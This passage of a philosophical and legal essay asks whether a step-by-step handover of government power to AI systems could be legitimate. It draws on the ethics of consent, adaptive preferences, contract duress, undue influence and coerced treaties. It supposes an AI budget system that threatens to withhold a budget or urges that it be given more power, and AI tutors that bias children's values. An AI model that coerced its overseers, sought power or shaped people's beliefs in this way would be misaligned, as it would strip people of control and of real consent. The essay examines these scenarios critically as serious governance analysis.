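Successionists can defend the handover on its merits. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans now pass on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture, not DNA. People are giving AIs their culture, including laughter, music, law and democracy, and those AIs will pass it on to later ones. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that the instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake. But natural selection doesn't determine what is right, and people who use contraception act against it without doing anything wrong. The comparison with children also overlooks that parents choose to have a child,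 whereas the grandmother never chose these descendants and voted against giving them power.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett similarly says he would let AIs control part of the future, just as he would let human children, even if they did not share his exact values. Kulveit replies that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so replacing them with AIs would require force or trickery. Barnett doubts that people care so much about posterity, because they are having fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. These examples suggest that people put their own lives first, but do not show that they would agree to the replacement of the children they do have.

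### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options available. They usually do this without noticing, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. Elster thought that satisfying such preferences was a poor test of whether a society was just, because a lack of options had produced them. He distinguished adaptation from learning, as when a woman prefers the city after living in both the city and the country. Unlike the fox, she has tried both options.

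Unlike the fox, the granddaughter never wanted human judges, but she has never had the chance to try them either. If the country had kept some human courts, and she had used both kinds and preferred the AI courts, her preference would look much more like learning.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against assuming that people with adaptive preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband and sons can eat more may understand what she is giving up and be making the best of bad options. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that hindered her flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better conditions.

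On this definition, the granddaughter's preference may not be adaptive, because she is healthy, educated and secure. It would be adaptive only if having a say in one's government is part of flourishing. Barnett would probably disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about that too, so the idea of adaptive preferences cannot settle their dispute.

### Approval after the fact

Parents often make children do things they resist, such as going to the dentist, and expect them to be glad of it later. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described this as a wager by the parent that the child will come to see the restrictions as wise. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in more detail in 1977. A defender of handovers could make the same wager on behalf of a whole country.

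Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that approval after the fact is not consent, because consent works by giving permission and so has to come first. In an example he borrows from Tziporah Kasachkoff, an owner who later approves of a theft cannot turn it into a loan. Gunderson adds that rights would protect people very little if everyone had to wait and see whether the victim eventually approved.

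Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, disagrees. He thinks consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation, and that people can do this afterwards. He distinguishes this from gratitude. In an example from Donald VanDeVeer, thugs knock a man out, so he misses a plane that later explodes. The man can be glad of what happened and still want the thugs in court. Similarly, the granddaughter could be glad of the life the handover gave her and still think parliament wronged her grandmother.

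Even on Chwang's view, then, the granddaughter can give up only her own complaints by approving, not her grandmother's or anyone else's. Dworkin's wager avoids this limit because the child grows up to be the adult who approves.

Another objection is that an act can itself cause people to approve of it later. If later approval justified an act, a brainwasher could justify anything he did to his victims by making them approve of it. Chwang generally argues that objections to later consent apply equally to consent given beforehand, which suggests a reply. A brainwasher can also produce agreement in advance, so the fault lies in the brainwashing, not the timing. That seems right, but the problem is harder to avoid when people's upbringing shapes their approval. The AI systems that received power under the handover also taught the people who now judge it, and could have shaped their opinions without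 anyone setting out to brainwash them.

Suppose we treat approval as evidence that the handover was good, and start out thinking it equally likely that the handover was good or bad. The table shows how much upbringing matters by comparing voters whose upbringing did not depend on the AI systems with voters whom the systems raised.

| | Would approve of a good handover | Would approve of a bad handover | Chance it was good, given that they approve |
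|---|---|---|---|
| Independent upbringing | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Upbringing by the AI systems | 95% | 90% | 51% |

In the first row, the chance that the handover was good, given that people approve of it, is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. In the second row it is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%, so approval hardly changes the estimate from 50%. Rejection would be more informative. If voters raised by the AI systems rejected the handover anyway, the chance that it was good would fall from 50% to about 33%. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever people would approve almost as readily of a bad handover as of a good one.

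Later approval might also never come. Critics of later consent point out that lightning could kill a person before she gives it. Similarly, a handover that went badly enough could leave nobody able to say that it had. Chwang answers that a reasonable expectation of approval may be enough. But one generation is poorly placed to form that expectation because, as Gunderson says, it cannot foresee the technologies and political debates that will shape later values.

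Gunderson's own proposal is more useful. Writing about genetic changes that children inherit, he argued that we should leave later people able to reason about right and wrong and to act on their conclusions, whatever they come to value. For a handover, this means asking whether the granddaughter could have come to disapprove of AI government and acted on that view.

Because she lives under the AI systems, her vote can be ordinary consent to their keeping power from now on, even if parliament was wrong to give it to them. But it can be consent only if a majority voting against them could remove them, and after the twentieth act it probably could not.

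### Knowing where a value came from

The American philosopher John Christman offers a test that looks at the history of a person's values. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he argues that a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it, as though it belonged to somebody else, after learning how she came to hold it and thinking it over. Her thinking must also be free of distorting influences, such as an upbringing that punished questions.

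Christman's test allows people to own values that they did not choose. A Catholic may know that she would probably have been a Muslim if she had grown up in Cairo, and still embrace her faith. The granddaughter could likewise learn that AI tutors had given her a low opinion of human judges, look into the matter, and keep the opinion. But if she discovered that the supplier had told the tutors to leave out cases in which human judges did better, she might well feel cheated. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some British adults a chatbot's hidden instructions, their views moved only about half as far as those of participants who had not seen them.

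But she would be judging her upbringing by standards she learned from it. Christman's requirement of undistorted thinking partly addresses this problem, but somebody has to decide which upbringings distort thinking, and the answer will be controversial. Still, the test can come out either way, which is an advantage over treating her contentment as suspect from the start.

### Earlier generations would have refused too

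Nobody chooses the culture that forms them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states and strict social hierarchies would follow. He thinks that while competition is strong, no generation really gets to choose the future. In a 2023 blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He also expects economic and technological change to become more than fifty times faster over the next century or so, in which case our descendants' values would be alien to us even if nobody built AI.

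Some changes that earlier generations would have rejected were clear improvements. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people, whereas in 2021, 94% did. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, long before most people approved (only 20% did in 1968), and growing up under the new law probably helped change people's minds. If a change were always suspect when it helped produce its own approval, this one would be suspect too, but hardly anyone thinks it is.

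This is the best argument against giving the grandmother a veto, but it does much less to show that her granddaughter's approval makes the handover legitimate. The bans wronged the couples whatever the majority thought, and people could explain why in 1958. Later approval did not make it right to abolish the bans. Someone who defends a handover in the same way needs reasons that were already good at the time of the twentieth act.

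Hanson himself is wary of later approval. In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he said that changes in values usually come at the end of a fight, after which the winners tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result, and he asked how far we can trust those stories.

### What might be different about AI

Hanson thinks people fear AIs more than future humans out of partiality for their own kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this charge in his essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* On his reconstruction, people who worry about AI think AIs are more likely than future humans to commit mass murder, or to want things that would leave the future worthless. If neither claim is true, the extra fear is unjustified. Garfinkel suggests the second claim could be true because human biology strongly favours certain values and AI systems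 need not share that bias. A human generation raised by AI would still have human biology, so the most important difference in the granddaughter's case is probably who controlled her upbringing.

Parents, teachers and priests have always shaped children, often to strengthen their own authority, but there are millions of them and they disagree with one another. If three companies supplied every tutor and companion in the country, a single decision could affect all the children at once. One company's decision affected many adults this way in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users quickly noticed the sudden change, and the company withdrew the update within days. People would find it much harder to notice a slight bias that had been there since they learned to read.

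Centralised influence is not new either, since many countries have had a state church or a single national broadcaster. AI could also widen a child's choices. A girl in a village with one school and one priest might hear more opinions from an honest chatbot than from everyone she knows. So the comparison depends on how many independent AI suppliers there are and whether their systems will argue against their makers' interests.

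How much later approval counts also depends on whether people can still dissent. The granddaughter's approval would mean more if she had met adults who lived without AI government or argued against it, and if parents could send their children to schools with human teachers. Rapid change could make dissent harder. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* accepts that values would drift in a human civilisation too, but points out that AI makes every kind of change faster, so the grandmother may still be alive when no one can be raised as she was.

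### Evidence of cultural influence so far

To measure whether AI affects the way people speak, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and using a new word is a much smaller change than adopting a new value.

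Experiments also suggest that AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike. In one by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025), 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with or without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) re-examined experiments in which people had brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ideas produced with ChatGPT were less varied. AI might improve each person's ideas, but a society whose members all have the same ideas has fewer alternatives to choose from.

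In two experiments with 2,582 participants, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side. Participants' views moved towards the side the assistant favoured, and most of them did not notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

That last result matters for Christman's test because these people kept the opinion even after learning something about where it came from. Perhaps they thought it over and accepted it. More probably, a short warning does not make people reconsider. If so, telling the granddaughter about her tutor's bias might not reveal whether her values were her own.

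The people in all of these studies mostly grew up without AI. The experiments measured what happened during or soon after a writing task, and none followed children. A child born when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is about four years old, so nobody can yet know what a generation raised with AI will value.

Research on television gives a better idea of what such a study could find. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread across Brazil of Rede Globo, a network that dominated the production of soap operas. Most of its leading female characters had one child or none. Because the signal reached different areas in different years, the researchers could compare places with and without it, and they found that women in areas with the signal had fewer children. So one company's stories can influence a personal decision across a country. Few people would say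 that the women's choices were not their own, and many of the women might have passed Christman's test. But they could also see larger families around them, and they could change their minds about having another child while they were still able to have one.

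## Would contract law set aside a handover agreed under pressure?

If the granddaughter came to regret the handover, she would want to know whether anyone could undo it. Courts already set aside some agreements because of how one side obtained them. Duress covers improper threats, undue influence covers abuse of trust, and unconscionability covers very one-sided bargains that the weaker party was in no position to refuse or understand.

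An act of parliament is not a contract, and few courts would strike one down because a company had put pressure on members. But most of the twenty acts would need a contract between the state and the company that supplies the AI systems, and a court could examine that contract.

A successful claim of improper pressure usually makes a contract voidable. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, teaching materials for law students, contrasts this with a contract that is void from the start. If a strong man forces a woman's hand to write her name, no contract exists. If he threatens her until she signs, the contract binds her until she has it set aside, and she may choose to keep it. A handover contract that a state signed under pressure would therefore stand until the state objected.

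### Improper threats

Many American courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Under section 175, the victim can set aside a contract if the other party's improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. The threat need not have been her only reason for agreeing, as long as it contributed substantially. Under section 176, a threat is improper if it is of a crime, a criminal prosecution or a bad-faith lawsuit, or if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract.

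In one of the Restatement's examples, a seller refuses to deliver goods it has already agreed to supply unless the buyer pays more. The buyer can escape the increase if it needs the goods urgently and cannot find them elsewhere, but not if it could have found them elsewhere and did not look.

If the AI supplier tried to get the twentieth act by threatening to switch off the budget system before its contract ended, the state would have a strong claim for the same reason, provided no other company could take over in time. Under the Restatement, suing for breach of contract counts as a reasonable alternative only if it would give effective relief in the victim's circumstances. A government that cannot pay next month's pensions cannot wait two years for damages. The supplier would have a stronger argument that the state should have sued if a judge could have ordered the supplier to keep the system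 running.

The state's position is much weaker if the contract has expired. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agency in Birmingham, sold almost only tickets for Pakistan's national airline, the only one flying direct between Britain and Pakistan. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end the agency's contract and reduced its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. It offered a new contract under which the agency would give up its claims. The airline refused to let one of the agency's directors take a draft away to read and show to a lawyer, and the agency signed.

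The trial judge later found that the airline had owed the largest sum in dispute, which the agency put at about £1.2 million. All five Supreme Court judges nevertheless rejected the agency's claim of duress. The airline had a legal right to end the contract and to cut the tickets, and it had genuinely believed that it did not owe that money.

English judges accept that a threat to do something lawful can occasionally be duress, but the majority found only two situations in which such claims had succeeded. In the first situation, someone uses knowledge of a crime to get something for himself. In a case from 1866, a bank hinted to a father that it might have his son prosecuted for forgery unless he took on the son's debts. In the second situation, someone who faces a legal claim uses disreputable means to leave the claimant little choice but to drop it. In one such case, the owners of a cargo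 ship broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China, then promised the customer another ship and full compensation. Once it was too late for the customer to find a ship elsewhere, the owners refused to supply the second one unless the customer gave up its claims.

Lord Burrows, the fifth judge, would have widened duress slightly to cover a demand to drop a claim if the party making it knew that it had no defence and had deliberately made the other side more vulnerable. The majority disagreed, because hard bargaining by a monopolist is not enough for duress in English law.

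An AI supplier that refused to renew an expired contract unless it also got the twentieth act would be acting much as the airline did, and an English court would probably call that hard bargaining. This would probably be so even if the supplier had lobbied to end the training of court clerks, because lobbying is lawful. The state would have to show something worse, such as lies or broken assurances, and then persuade the court to extend a rule about dropping legal claims to cover a demand for power. The judges advised caution about any extension.

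An American court might be more receptive. Section 176 also covers some threats of lawful action if the resulting bargain is unfair, for example when the threatening party's earlier unfair dealing made the threat much more effective. Martin's podcast for law students, *Duress and Undue Influence*, describes these as cases in which one party is at the other's mercy. The rule would fit quite well if the supplier had dishonestly persuaded the state to dismiss its own experts. The same contract might therefore bind a government under English law but be voidable under American law.

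A firm that automates because its rival has cannot rely on duress to set the contract aside. Birch made no threat to Ash when it bought its software, and Ash's supplier did nothing improper by selling to both firms.

### When a third party makes the threat

Under the Restatement, a victim threatened by someone outside the contract can still escape it, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and had already given something in return or relied on the deal. A promise to pay or do the work counts as giving something in return.

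Suppose a foreign state threatens to sabotage a country's ports unless the country puts a particular company's AI in charge of them. If the company knew of the threat when it signed, the country could have the contract set aside. If the company neither knew of the threat nor had reason to suspect it, the contract would stand, and the country could complain only about the foreign state. This rule protects honest businesses, but it may leave the country with an AI system that it accepted only because of the threat.

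The seventeenth act, on air defences, is different because the hostile neighbour was not using its missiles to get the contract signed. Courts usually treat such danger as a background circumstance. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), an American court considered the 1938 sale of a Picasso by a Jewish couple who needed money to escape Fascist Italy. The court accepted that the couple had been under great pressure, but held that this was not duress because the buyers had not caused it.

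The outcome is less clear if the budget system itself, without instructions from the supplier, told members that it would withhold next year's budget. The Restatement holds a party responsible for duress by its agents, but software is not normally a legal agent. A court would probably still hold the supplier responsible for a threat its product made on its behalf, at least if the supplier knew about it and tried to enforce the contract anyway.

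### The conduct of the party applying pressure

Judges have often described duress as a threat that "overbore" the victim's will. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, argue that this wrongly places the fault in the victim rather than in the person making the threat. Someone who hands over her purse at gunpoint has weighed her options and made a sensible decision, so her will is still working.

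They support this with two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In the first case he tells the owner he will stop coming unless he is let in, which will cost the club $1,000. In the second he says he will spread false rumours, which will also cost it $1,000. The owner feels the same pressure and lets him in both times, but only the second agreement is defective, because of how the man behaved.

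Kiener and Patterson base their explanation on an idea from the seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. When you claim a right under a contract, you tell another person that she owes you something. You have the standing to do this only if you treated her as entitled to decide for herself when you sought her agreement. If you broke the rules for obtaining consent, you have no standing to rely on her consent, even though she gave it. They compare this to a police officer who cannot use a confession obtained by torture, whatever the suspect's state of mind. The victim of duress can cancel the contract, or she can keep it and so restore the other party's standing, which explains why the contract is voidable rather than void. But she may lose the right to cancel if she had an adequate legal remedy at the time and did not use it.

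This approach has a practical advantage for a handover, because a court could examine the supplier's messages and threats without having to find out what several hundred members of parliament felt when they voted.

However, it depends on knowing the rules for obtaining consent, and Kiener and Patterson's examples conflict on the case that matters most here. In one, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. They call this coercive. But they say that a supplier in a New York case, which raised its prices halfway through a contract, could legitimately have demanded the higher prices before the contract was made. The machine-part supplier seems to be doing just that. Perhaps exploiting an emergency is worse than ordinary bargaining, but they do not say how a court should tell the two apart. If a state could not run without an AI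 supplier whose contract had expired, the supplier could cite the New York example and the state could cite the machine part.

Under this approach, a supplier who does nothing wrong also keeps its contract, however few options the state had. Kiener and Patterson accept this because, as Wertheimer argued about surgery, people in desperate situations need to be able to make binding agreements.

### Trusted advisers

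A person can also sign something disastrous because she trusts whoever recommends it. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000. The sisterhood's rules required obedience and forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. The English Court of Appeal thought Miss Allcard could have recovered whatever remained of the money when she left, although Miss Skinner had not behaved dishonestly. But the majority held that she had waited too long to sue, about six years.

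The modern English rules come from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a group of appeals mostly about wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls explained that a claimant usually needs to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for explanation, as giving away her house would but a modest birthday present would not. Unless the other party can then show that she acted freely, the court may infer undue influence. The American rule, as Martin summarises it, covers unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who is justified in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare.

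Undue influence fits the twentieth act better than duress does. Suppose the state's budget system, which members have come to trust, recommends that parliament give the AI systems the final say. A transfer of power that members cannot take back calls for explanation, unlike the use of software to choose tax audits. The state would not need to prove a threat or a lie. If a court followed *Allcard*, the state would not need to prove bad intentions either, so the supplier could lose even if nobody there had meant the system to push for more power.

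The supplier's first defence would be that it is a seller and not an adviser. Its contract would probably state that the government had not relied on its recommendations. Courts look at how the parties actually behaved, but they are reluctant to find a relationship of trust between organisations that both have lawyers. Kiener and Patterson think the difference between a seller and an adviser should matter a great deal. Aggressive bargaining is normal between businesses, but a trustee must put someone else's interests first and can be disqualified for applying even mild pressure to make a deal that benefits him. So the case may depend on whether a court sees the budget system as an ordinary product or a trusted adviser. It seems closer to an adviser, because it has told members what to spend for years.

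### Independent advice when everyone uses AI

The supplier's better defence would be that parliament took independent advice. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists the lack of such advice among the factors that point to undue influence, along with an unfair bargain and a person who is easily persuaded.

Courts sometimes give legal advice surprising weight. Gan (2013), in *Contractual Duress and Relations of Power*, discusses a Massachusetts case about a woman who was pregnant and already had three children. Her fiancé, a doctor, would not marry her unless she signed an agreement giving up alimony. Her lawyer told her not to sign, but she did so in tears two days before the wedding. After the divorce, her husband kept assets worth more than eighteen times hers. The court rejected her claim of duress, partly because she had had her own lawyer. Gan objects that the court ignored her pregnancy,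 her job prospects and her dependence on his income. The lawyer's warning had not given her a better alternative to signing.

Lord Nicholls similarly noted in *Etridge* that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. Even so, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a fairly low standard for banks. A bank can normally rely on written confirmation from a solicitor who has met the wife without her husband, explained the risks and told her she has a choice. That solicitor may also act for the husband or the bank, because the judges thought a separate one would often cost too much.

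By that standard, a member of parliament would be independently advised if she discussed the twentieth act with a lawyer who had no ties to the supplier. But the lawyer might use AI to analyse the contract. Using the supplier's own AI would be much like leaving the husband in the room. Another company's AI would be outside the supplier's control but might still have the same blind spots, because AI companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text.

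Suppose the government consults five lawyers, and each has a 20% chance of missing a clause that makes the handover irreversible. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same model and repeat its answer, the chance is 20%. If these two situations are equally likely, the overall chance is about 10%. The numbers are invented, but a government that pays for five opinions might in effect get only one.

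The law of undue influence developed to deal with disloyal advisers, and it barely addresses loyal ones who all make the same mistake. A court would probably accept five lawyers as independent if each owed the state a separate duty, even if they had all used the same software.

### One-sided bargains

Unconscionability can apply even without a threat or a relationship of trust. The best-known American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams, who was raising seven children on a government allowance of $218 a month, had bought household goods on credit from a Washington shop for five years. The contract spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the shop tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. The appeals court said that a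 contract may be unconscionable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contract was unconscionable.

An AI supplier could write its contracts in the same way, so that if the state cancelled one service, the supplier could withdraw them all. Each new delegation would then put the earlier ones at risk, as each purchase did for Williams. Under contract law, courts generally judge agreements one at a time and don't object to a long series of small ones, so a clause like this would probably give a court its best chance of dealing with step-by-step delegation.

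In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a contract that required food-delivery drivers to take disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting arbitration cost about US$14,500, which was most of what David Heller earned in a year. The majority held the arbitration clause invalid because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was very bad for him. Heller did not have to prove that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of him. The judges said that people may be unable to protect themselves because they urgently need the deal, or because only the other side understands its terms. Both could be true of a parliament that has lost its experts and cannot run the country without the supplier.

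English law is narrower. In the airline case, the UK Supreme Court explained that the stronger party must have exploited the weaker one in a morally culpable way, and that the result must be oppressive, not merely hard. Nearly all the successful claimants have been individuals who were old, ill, drunk or uneducated. Lord Burrows thought that a company in a very weak bargaining position might also qualify, but extending the rule to a government would be a much bigger step.

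Courts have also enforced very one-sided bargains. In April 1942, when people in occupied Greece were starving, Eugenia Demotsis borrowed 500,000 drachmas and promised to repay $2,000 with 8% interest. She later said the drachmas had been worth $25. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949), a Texas trial court reduced the debt to $750, but the appeal court restored the full $2,000 because she had received exactly what she was promised. She had argued that the loan was worth too little to support the contract, not that the contract was unconscionable, and a court today might rule more favorably for her.

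Courts normally judge whether a contract was fair when it was signed. If the contract for the first act was reasonable then, it would not become unconscionable because the state later depended on the supplier. But the Canadian court's remedy, which removed only the arbitration clause from Heller's contract, could be useful for later contracts. A court could similarly strike out a term that stopped the state from leaving, while the software in its hospitals kept running.

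### Which kinds of pressure the law covers

The table gives the likely result if the state asked a court to set aside its contract. It includes misrepresentation, a separate doctrine that covers false statements.

| How the state came to agree | Closest doctrine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Other states had already automated | Duress | Fails, unless the supplier or someone it knew of used a threat to get the contract |
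| The supplier threatened to break an existing contract | Duress | Strong claim if there was no reasonable alternative |
| The supplier refused to renew an expired contract | Duress | Fails in England, possible in the United States if the supplier had dealt unfairly |
| The supplier falsely said that parliament could reverse the act | Misrepresentation | Strong claim if the statement influenced the decision |
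| A trusted system recommended more power for itself | Undue influence | Good claim, unless members took independent advice |
| The state had lost its experts and accepted one-sided terms | Unconscionability | Possible in Canada or the United States, unlikely in England |
| Voters had grown up with AI government | None | Fails |

Nobody threatened or deceived the voters in the last row, and they didn't sign anything. If AI tutors had deliberately taught them to distrust human judges, undue influence would describe the case quite well, but that doctrine protects people who make gifts and contracts and doesn't extend to voting.

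### What a court could not do

Normally only the parties to a contract can have it set aside. The grandmother who voted against the twentieth act never signed the supplier's contract, so she could not ask a court to cancel it. The state could, but its government would have to decide to sue, perhaps against the advice of the budget system. After the twentieth act, the systems that benefited from the contract would control the money for the lawsuit.

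The state would also have to act quickly once the pressure ended. Miss Allcard could not recover her money because she waited six years, and if a victim of duress keeps performing a contract after the threat has gone, a court may treat them as having accepted it. In a slow handover, people could get used to a contract before they see what is wrong with it.

Even a state that won its case might not get back what it had lost. Martin explains that a court that cancels a contract usually tries to put both parties where they would have been without it. A judge can order the supplier to return money or data, but not to restore the experienced clerks the state has lost. If the supplier had to withdraw its systems at once, the state could end up worse off than before it sued.

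*Beyond Liberty* (Hafiz, 2016) argues that accounts of economic coercion have focused on individual liberty and given too little attention to background conditions and the distribution of wealth, and that judges in private disputes should consider both. English judges have mostly refused. In the airline case, they said that it was for Parliament to regulate unequal bargaining power. That is a reasonable answer for a travel agency, which can ask Parliament for a better law, but it does not help a parliament that is itself the weaker party when the supplier demands its lawmaking power in return.

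Until the twentieth act, though, parliament, unlike a travel agency, can pass a law that cancels the contract. It would not have to prove duress or show that the supplier did anything wrong. It might have to pay compensation, particularly to a foreign company that an investment treaty protects, and it would still need people to do the work.

After the twentieth act, both remedies depend on the AI systems. Hafiz quotes Thomas Hobbes, who held that agreements become valid only once there is a power strong enough to make people keep them. Cancelling an agreement also requires such a power, and by then only the systems would have it.

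## How have states and courts treated transfers of power made under pressure?

No higher authority can enforce a treaty between states the way a state can enforce a court's decision about a contract. Until the twentieth century, lawyers generally held a state to a treaty even if it had signed under threat of force. This was harsh, but most wars ended in a treaty that the loser signed under pressure. If pressure had made those treaties invalid, any loser could have rejected the peace as soon as it felt strong enough to fight again.

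By the 1960s legal opinion had changed. The record of the International Law Commission's *826th Meeting* (1966) includes a remark that lawyers could no longer accept the old rule, which upheld even treaties made "at pistol point". The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, was then drafting what became the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969).

### Articles 51 and 52

Article 51 of the Convention covers coercion of the person who signs. In the wording reproduced by AALCO, which advises Asian and African states on international law, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative "through acts or threats directed against him". Article 52 covers threats against the state itself, and voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

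Both articles would fit the case of Emil Hácha, the elderly president of Czecho-Slovakia, whom Hitler received in Berlin in March 1939. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and Hácha collapsed during the meeting. A doctor revived him with an injection, and he then signed a document placing the Czech people under German protection. Göring's threat was directed at the state, and the treatment of Hácha was close to coercion of a representative.

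A coerced treaty has no force from the start, unlike a contract signed under duress. Under Article 45, a state that goes on applying a treaty can lose the right to challenge it for fraud or error, but not for coercion, so delay would not defeat its claim as it did Miss Allcard's. Article 44 also bars splitting up a coerced treaty, so a state cannot keep only the clauses it likes.

The rule applies only to unlawful force, so peace terms imposed on a defeated aggressor can be valid. The Convention does not apply to treaties made before it took effect, and lawyers normally judge an old treaty by the law of its own time. According to AALCO, the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, objected during the drafting that the rule on force should apply further back in time.

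A state that claims it was coerced must also prove it. In 1972 Britain took a fishing dispute with Iceland to the International Court of Justice, relying on an agreement from 1961. Iceland replied by letter that it had made the agreement while the Royal Navy was using force against its attempts to police its waters. The judges accepted that a treaty made under a threat of force would be void, but dismissed Iceland's charge as too vague and unsupported by evidence.

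### Economic pressure

Some members of the Commission thought that a threat to strangle a country's economy should also count as coercion. The majority settled on the word "force" and left its meaning to later interpretation of the Charter. Many newly independent states disliked this. AALCO records that most members of an Asian-African sub-committee wanted to add the words "or by economic or political pressure", though the Japanese member did not. In a debate at the United Nations, one delegation said such pressure was as frequent and as dangerous as force.

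At the conference in Vienna, nineteen states proposed an amendment that would have defined force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that the words were too vague for a rule that would make treaties void, and that a state which regretted a bargain could always claim it had been pressured. The sponsors dropped the amendment in return for a separate declaration, published by the United Nations (1969), which "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure by one state to coerce another into a treaty. The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act and not of the Convention, so it does not make any treaty void. A year later, the United Nations General Assembly adopted another declaration, which recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion but did not change the treaty rule either.

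The Western governments had a point, because a poor country that needs a loan always negotiates under economic pressure, and nobody would lend to it if it could later declare the agreement void. Wertheimer and Miller make the same argument about the surgical patient. But the argument is strongest when the pressure comes from circumstances. The declaration more narrowly condemns pressure that one state applies to coerce another, and the drafters could have tried to build a rule on that.

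If one state threatened to cut off another's supply of computer chips unless it put a company's AI in charge of its ports, the threat would breach the spirit of the declaration. But if the second state gave in and signed a treaty, Article 52 would probably not release it. A threat by the supplier itself would fall outside both articles, because a contract between a state and a company is not a treaty.

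### Land cessions by Native American nations

The United States made several hundred treaties with Native American nations before 1871, and many of them transferred land. The historian Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that most of these transfers fell between a voluntary sale and a conquest. Native nations often sold their land, but under rules that Americans increasingly wrote for themselves.

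Some of the pressure was economic. In February 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts. He explained that people who could not pay their debts "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". He added that if any tribe took up arms, the government should seize its whole country and drive its people across the Mississippi.

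Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how Native peoples around the Great Lakes had earlier kept much of their independence because Europeans needed them as allies and trading partners. That need had largely disappeared by 1815. Settlers wanted Native land far more than Native labour, so these nations had little bargaining power from withholding their labour.

The United States' taking of the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux is one of the clearest cases. Under a treaty of 1868, the Sioux could give up reservation land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. After prospectors found gold in the hills, Congress voted in 1876 to stop the Sioux's food rations unless they gave up the land. By then the Sioux depended on the rations because they had lost most of their hunting. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed, and Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

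Federal courts gave tribes little help. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), Kiowa leaders alleged that officials had obtained signatures for a land cession by fraud and had never reached the three-quarters of adult men that the treaty required. The Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty even if the allegations were true, so the cession did not need the signatures.

According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a tribe needed a special law from Congress before it could sue for damages, and getting one often took years. Even then, the tribe might already have signed away its claim. The federal government disposed of 87,000 acres of the Klamath reservation in Oregon, and Congress later offered the Klamath and their neighbours $108,750 if they first gave up all further claims. In *Klamath Indians v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that the release was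 valid and would not infer duress from incomplete findings. Congress then passed another law to let the case go ahead, and in 1938 the Court upheld an award of more than $5 million.

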